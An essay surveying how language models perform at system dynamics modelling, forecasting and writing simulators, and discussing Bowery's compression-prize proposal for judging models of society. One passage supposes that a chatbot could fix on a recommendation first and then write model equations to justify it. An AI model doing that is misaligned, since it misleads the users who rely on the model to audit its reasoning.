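*From Text to Map* (Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the System Dynamics Bot, a program that uses a language model to turn text into a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join causes to their effects. The researchers tested it on the texts accompanying 20 published diagrams and on short written answers from 30 volunteers, which three modellers had turned into diagrams by hand. The bot found about 60 percent of the links and feedback loops in these diagrams.

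Morecroft (2025), in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*, considered both tests weak. He wrote his doctorate under Forrester and has worked in the field for 50 years. He pointed out that the published texts described loops a modeller had already found. One came from Forrester's model of a growing company, in which managers order new capacity when customers wait too long for delivery. Real managers would mention many other influences on investment, and it took Forrester's judgement to see that the delivery delay dominated in that company. The volunteers had read less than a page about a shrinking lake in Iran, and their answers contained almost no loops. Morecroft expected the bot to improve, but he thinks a modeller's skill lies largely in choosing what to leave out.

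An experiment with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, supports his view. In *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025) gave it three textbook stories, each illustrating a well-known feedback pattern. Without guidance, it tended to produce too many variables and therefore too many links. It recognised two of the patterns every time, but identified the third, in which growth runs into a constraint, only after the researchers defined the patterns for it.

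Language models do much better when the text states every link. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models on translating sentences into diagrams and following instructions. The best scored 92.9 percent overall, and another made no mistakes in translation. GPT-4o found every link but often gave the wrong sign when both quantities were falling. A plus sign means that two quantities move in the same direction, so "fewer chickens, fewer eggs" takes a plus, which students also find confusing.

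Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, tested seven newer language models on a wider range of tasks. Some tests use invented nouns so that the models cannot rely on what they have read about the subject. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the seven.

| Task | Causal diagrams | Stock-and-flow models |
|---|---|---|
| Translate simple sentences about invented things | 83–100% | 78–89% |
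| Add links to an existing model | 63–100% | 44–89% |
| Follow instructions, such as a minimum number of loops | 67–89% | 33–67% |
| Include the causes that experts consider essential in a real case | 0–33% | 33–67% |
| Correct errors in a model's equations | Not tested | 0–43% |

The fourth row matters most for modelling a society, but it rests on only three tests for each kind of model, so a score of 33 percent means one success. The last row shows poor results for repairing faulty models, but when Metcalf and Schoenberg asked the same language models to discuss a faulty model instead, the language models identified and explained 71 to 100 percent of the errors. Feeding those explanations back to the tool that writes the equations might therefore improve the repairs. Developers have also released much stronger language models since these tests.

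*Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 beat the class average on a midterm and a final examination. The language models were good at identifying stocks and writing equations, but weaker at drawing how a system would behave over time. Forrester said that people, too, describe a system's structure better than they predict its behaviour. The language models may only have had trouble with drawing, and their weakness matters little when a computer runs the simulation.

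Companies that keep their system dynamics models secret may prefer a language model that runs on their own machines. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants (2026)*, the best such language model passed 77 percent of the diagram tests, level with the weakest commercial service.

### Why each field might need the other

At the 2025 System Dynamics Conference, Donald Martin of the Global Institute for the Learning Society argued for combining the two fields. *How AI Can Help System Dynamics (SD)* (Martin, 2025) begins with an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had treated health care spending as a measure of need. But poverty, poor access to doctors and distrust of the health system reduce some people's spending however ill they are, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. Martin drew the missing causes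 as a diagram of loops. He argued that developers make some of their most consequential choices when they define the problem, before they train anything, and that system dynamics would help them understand the society around their product.

His example shows that the developers needed to know why people spend money on health care. It is weaker evidence for system dynamics in particular, because a doctor who worked in a poor neighbourhood could have warned them without a diagram, and Martin's diagram was not a simulation.

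The other half of his argument is that the method is hard to learn. After a workshop in 2019, a product manager at a large technology company told Martin that he loved the approach but that "the tools are just too expensive and hard to use". Martin calls this a capability trap, in which people are too busy to learn a better way of working and stay busy because they have not learned it. An assistant that answers questions in ordinary language could help them escape it. He warned his colleagues against concentrating on the mechanics of diagrams and equations, since he regards building models in groups as central to the practice.

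Tools that make modelling easier may not spread the part of the method that Forrester valued. Language models have so far been better at diagrams than at working simulations, so they could make it easier to produce the kind of systems thinking he distrusted. Schoenberg and colleagues share this worry, and also expect that some users will skip thinking a system through because the software gives them a finished picture.

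Metcalf and Schoenberg go further than Martin. They argue that people can use AI responsibly on society's problems only if it builds explicit simulation models, because users can examine a model's assumptions but cannot follow a chatbot's reasoning. Critics can challenge a written model, but the advice may not have come from it, since a chatbot could settle on a recommendation first and then write equations that support it. To check, a user would have to change the assumptions and see whether the advice changes with them.

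### Have language models absorbed what people know?

Modellers call the unwritten knowledge that Forrester collected in interviews the *mental database*. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing, including memoirs, trade forums and complaints about employers, so modellers may now be able to get some of this knowledge without interviews.

Bowery thinks AI can help build these models. In his 2026 post *The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been*, he takes the success of language models in prediction markets as a sign that they have absorbed part of what Forrester collected in interviews, though probably only a small fraction. He suggests interviewing a language model instead of people, asking it to play the members of an organisation one after another. He would use a version that has not yet been trained to be a well-behaved assistant.

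This could work for knowledge that is common to many organisations. A language model trained on Sterman's study of the Beer Distribution Game may describe the players' mistake better than the players could. But when the knowledge is specific to one organisation, a language model is like the newcomers in Forrester's thought experiment, who had the company's written instructions but no experience of working there. Morecroft concedes that the internet has blurred the line between written and mental information, but he thinks modellers will always need to talk to experienced people. He notes that factory managers often trust a casual conversation or a walk around the plant more than the official database.

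Forrester thought that interviewing decision-makers was not enough. In a 1980 passage that Schoenberg and colleagues quote, he insisted that a modeller must also live and work among them and watch what they do. Schoenberg and colleagues add that some people hardly appear in online text, including children, many older people, indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access. A model of a city based on a chatbot's answers might therefore be least reliable about the residents who matter most to the city's policies.

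What people write also includes their errors. Morecroft divides the mental database into what people know about structure and policies, what they have seen happen, and what they expect to happen. Like Forrester, he thinks the expectations are often misleading. A language model learns from a mixture of all three, so it is safer to ask it only for the rules that people follow and to work out the consequences by simulation. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models (2025)* takes a first step in this direction with Democritus, a system that extracts maps of causes in economics, biology and archaeology. Its developers have left simulation for later and expect to need human experts to check the results.

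### Forecasting an event and predicting a policy

Language models have become very good at forecasting. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison by Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the cup, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

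These results are impressive, but forecasting an event does not require knowing its causes. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, yet nobody can prevent rain by pushing the needle back up. A forecaster asked whether unemployment will exceed 5 percent in December can look at recent figures, surveys of employers and what usually happens next. A minister considering a tax on computing needs to know how employers would respond to something they have never faced, and there may be no earlier case to consult. Even after introducing the tax, she could not observe what would have happened without it.

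Asking forecasters conditional questions solves only part of the problem. They could be right that unemployment will be higher if the government passes an emergency jobs programme, even if the programme creates jobs, because governments pass such programmes when unemployment is about to rise. In *Machine Demons*, Pardo-Guerra (2026) makes a similar complaint about machine learning in sociology. He argues that an algorithm that predicts imprisonment from the characteristics of a neighbourhood has found a regularity, which researchers then interpret as causal.

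The same gap appears in simulators written by AI. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that simulate factories, computer systems, pharmacies and loan offices from documents that state the rules. They then tested whether the programs could predict what would happen if something changed. In one loan office, every applicant on record had taken exactly one day to fill in a form. One program reproduced the history perfectly, but it ignored the recorded times and always assumed one day. When the researchers changed an applicant's time to one second, the program's answer was a day late.

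Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4 percent of the total. Checking whether each program could reproduce the past caught only 70 of them. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues' own checks let through only 5, while accepting 80 percent of all answers. Before accepting an answer, their software changes the same kind of input in another case, such as making a different applicant take an hour longer, and checks whether the right results change.

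The low error rate of 4.4 percent suggests that AI can already build useful simulators where the rules are written down, but no one has done this for a society. The checks also depend on written rules, so a modeller of a city could not apply most of them without first settling the questions that Forrester and his critics argued about.

### Forrester's tests and Sterman's statistics

In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge published a set of tests for judging models, sorted into three groups. They thought that confidence in a model should grow as it passes more of the tests, and that no single test was enough to judge it.

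| Group | What the modeller asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Do the rules match what people in the system do, and do they make sense in extreme conditions? | An empty stockroom cannot ship goods |
| Behaviour | Do the model's own loops produce the problem, and do its surprises turn out to be real? | A model of diabetes produced a result that doctors had once seen and dismissed |
| Policy | After a real change of policy, does the system respond as the model did? | Visa matched MasterCard's new cards within a year, as a simulation had predicted |

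The policy tests are closest to what a government needs, but somebody has to try the policy first. The other tests can expose a bad model, but they depend heavily on judgement and do not produce a score. Two rival models of a city could pass them all and still disagree about housing. The people who apply the tests often built the model themselves.

In 2018, Sterman called on the field to adopt modern statistical estimation. The modeller has a computer search for the values that fit the data best, rather than adjusting the model until its curves look right. The computer also works out how far each value could move before the fit became clearly worse. This gives a range for each value, and a wide range means the data cannot determine it precisely.

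According to Schoenberg and colleagues, Sterman also cited Forrester's view that big data and machine learning would probably create unprecedented opportunities for modellers. They take Forrester to have wanted such tools to improve models, not to replace the modeller's causal reasoning. This is compatible with Winston's recollection that Forrester opposed an AI laboratory in the 1970s, since he could have welcomed the tools without wanting a laboratory devoted to them.

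Estimation works best when modellers already agree on the equations. It helps less in choosing between Forrester's model of the world and an economist's, which have different variables and may use different data.

### The shortest program wins

James Bowery, an independent programmer, would judge between competing models by a single measure, program length. His compression prizes would go to whoever wrote the shortest program that exactly reproduced an agreed body of social data, including its errors.

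In a blog post, Bowery (2019) called for a prize for a unified model of society. He borrowed the format from the Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has run since 2006. According to CoRecursive's *The Hutter Prize*, contestants compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing any characters, and each 1 percent improvement earns €5,000 from a fund of €500,000. Bowery says that in 2005 he suggested a prize for compressing Wikipedia.

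Compression favours explanation because a program must store whatever its rules don't explain. Suppose a factory's records show whether it was hiring or laying people off in each of 1,000 weeks. Storing each week as a one or a zero takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose the factory usually hires for 50 weeks and then lays people off for 50, and a programmer can state this rule in 60 bits. If the rule fails in 10 weeks, the program must also list those weeks. Identifying one week among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 100 bits and the whole program about 160.

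| Program | Bits for rules | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the record | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Has the 50-week rule, with 10 exceptions | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Adds a rule about holidays, which leaves 3 exceptions | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Adds a rule about the manager's moods, which leaves 8 exceptions | 100 | 80 | 180 |

Each additional rule takes 40 bits to state. The holiday rule saves 70 bits, so it is worth including. The rule about moods saves only 20, so the program is shorter without it. Anyone protecting a favourite theory by adding special cases would need extra bits for each one.

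*Hume's Guillotine*, a web page where Bowery sets out the method under the name jabowery, uses pi to show what this approach can find. A short program can calculate the first billion bits of pi, although they look random and incompressible by the usual statistical measures. Only somebody who had found such a program could predict the next bit. Bowery relies on the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction from the 1960s gives more weight to shorter programs. Solomonoff's theory, though, averages over every program that fits the data instead of picking the shortest, and it concerns how the same data continue.

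In *The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been*, Bowery planned to use 100 megabytes of compressed US government data in the first round of the contest and a hundred times as much in the third. Judges would run each program and compare its output with the original file, bit by bit. They would also check that the source code explains the model, and the winner would have to publish that code. This would leave judges little room for favouritism, an advantage over a committee of experts.

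### Noise, machines and the choice of data

Matt Mahoney, who has helped to judge the Hutter Prize, raised several objections in an email exchange with Bowery in November 2025. Mahoney thinks compression is an excellent test of language models but a poor one for statistics about people, which contain a faint signal and a lot of noise. He later compared the problem to video. Viewers notice only a tiny part of what a video file contains, so a contest to compress video exactly would mostly test how well entrants compress details nobody sees.

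Bowery replies that what one person considers noise may contain information that another person could find. If contestants could discard whatever they considered noise, they would discard the facts that contradicted their theories. He also argues that social data are far smaller than video and that people collect them much more carefully.

His argument for keeping everything is sound, but Mahoney is right about the incentives. Suppose that noise makes up 99 percent of a compressed file. A theory that halves the remaining 1 percent shortens the file by 0.5 percent, while packing the noise 1 percent more tightly saves almost twice as much. Bowery's first trial with census data on American counties shows how much packing matters. According to a post in *The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been*, a general-purpose compression program reduced the file to 33.0 megabytes, and one designed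 for tables of numbers reduced it to 37.5. The first result was 12 percent smaller, though neither program contains any theory of society.

Raw data also need cleaning. Charles Sinclair Smith, who helped to found the US Energy Information Administration, told Bowery that cleaning accounted for more than 90 percent of the cost of such work. Smith once had to track down a man in a nursing home because only he knew how he had converted a set of figures. In one of his best arguments, Bowery replies that Smith could have written the conversion as a short program and published it with the original figures, so that critics could see exactly what he had changed and how many bits the conversion added.

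Mahoney also objects that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a huge body of data. But a few bits may be enough to favour one group over another, and the choice of language can hide them. Bowery accepts that some ambiguity remains, but considers it tiny beside the freedom that academics and think tanks now have to argue for whatever they like. He would reduce it by also counting the length of a description of the machine that runs the program, and a prize could reduce it further by fixing the language before anyone enters. Even so, a lead of 30 bits, like the one in the factory example, would mean nothing, while a lead of many thousands would be hard to attribute to the choice of language.

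Nobody can prove that a program is the shortest possible, either. Bowery points out that scientists never know whether their best theory is the best possible. Mahoney concludes that the winning theory will be the one on which people have spent the most effort. A rich lobby could therefore gain an advantage by hiring more programmers than a poor one.

Mahoney's most concrete example was about the choice of data. In a contest to find out whether covid vaccines were safe and effective, the organisers would have to decide whether to include studies that vaccine makers paid for, and what to do about Turkmenistan, which reported no cases at all. Bowery concedes that this choice is subjective. In his second round, rival schools of thought would each contribute data, and everyone would have to compress all of it. He imagines a company that makes every thermometer in the world and has them show water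 boiling at 101°C. These readings would conflict with other measurements, so the shortest program would include a correction for the thermometers. He expects the bias in other sources to be detected in the same way.

This works when somebody else has measured the same thing or something closely related. It cannot recover what nobody recorded, so the people missing from online text could be missing here too. Forrester would have objected that the contest leaves out most of what managers and officials know. Bowery agrees that somebody has to collect this knowledge, and thinks the problem is how to pay for that work.

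### Does compressing the past reveal causes?

Bowery claims that his method can discover "what causes what even in the absence of experimental controls". This is his most important claim for policy and the hardest to accept. The three mining towns whose output was identical for 40 years show why. In year 40, the shortest program for any of them has output growing by 4 percent a year. Adding a limit on the ore would make the program longer without explaining any of the data so far, so the contest would select a model of endless growth for all three towns. World3 would lose in the same way on data from 1900 to 1970, because a smooth growth curve needs far fewer bits than a model of limits that the world had not yet reached.

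More data could make the method work. If the file included the records of hundreds of exhausted mines, one rule about ore would explain them all, and the same rule would cover the three towns without any addition. This is the best argument for Bowery's insistence on a wide range of data. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, which have adopted different policies at different times, and a program that explained their histories would have to account for many of those changes. But the file would contain no data on the effects of a policy that no county has ever tried.

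Bowery also argues that disputes about causes arise from statistics, which treat time only as a label. He thinks a program that calculates each state of a system from the one before, as physicists do with planets, avoids them. Simulations do have this advantage over simple correlations, but the program for the loan office was also a simulation, and it still had the cause wrong. Every applicant had taken a day, so a program that read the actual times would have had no advantage in a compression contest.

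In his own experiments with the county data, one run of his model projected a sudden breakdown, while runs with other settings put it as much as 45 years in the future. These were early trials on a home computer, and he did not present them as forecasts. But they also show that a modeller can compress past data well and still be very unsure about what comes next.

The contest counts an entry's own size against it, which keeps the contest fair but limits the use of AI. A large language model can compress Wikipedia better than any winner, but it is too large to win. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes scoring entrants on how well they predict future text with a fixed amount of computing. Bowery's contest partly avoids this problem because anyone may use AI to write a short program.

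Scoring on future data would also suit a social contest. Bowery opposes hidden test data because whoever guards them could leak them, and with so much money at stake a losing side would always suspect cheating. Next year's census can't be leaked because nobody has it yet. But a contest on slow processes such as migration or ageing might take decades to produce a clear winner.

Bowery has published his county data but has not yet asked donors to contribute to the prize fund, so his central claim remains untested. Economists could test it cheaply on past policies whose effects they know from randomised trials. Contestants would compress data from before each trial into programs, and the organisers would check whether the shorter programs predicted the effects more accurately than the longer ones. They would also check whether any of the programs did better than a system dynamics model built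 from interviews.
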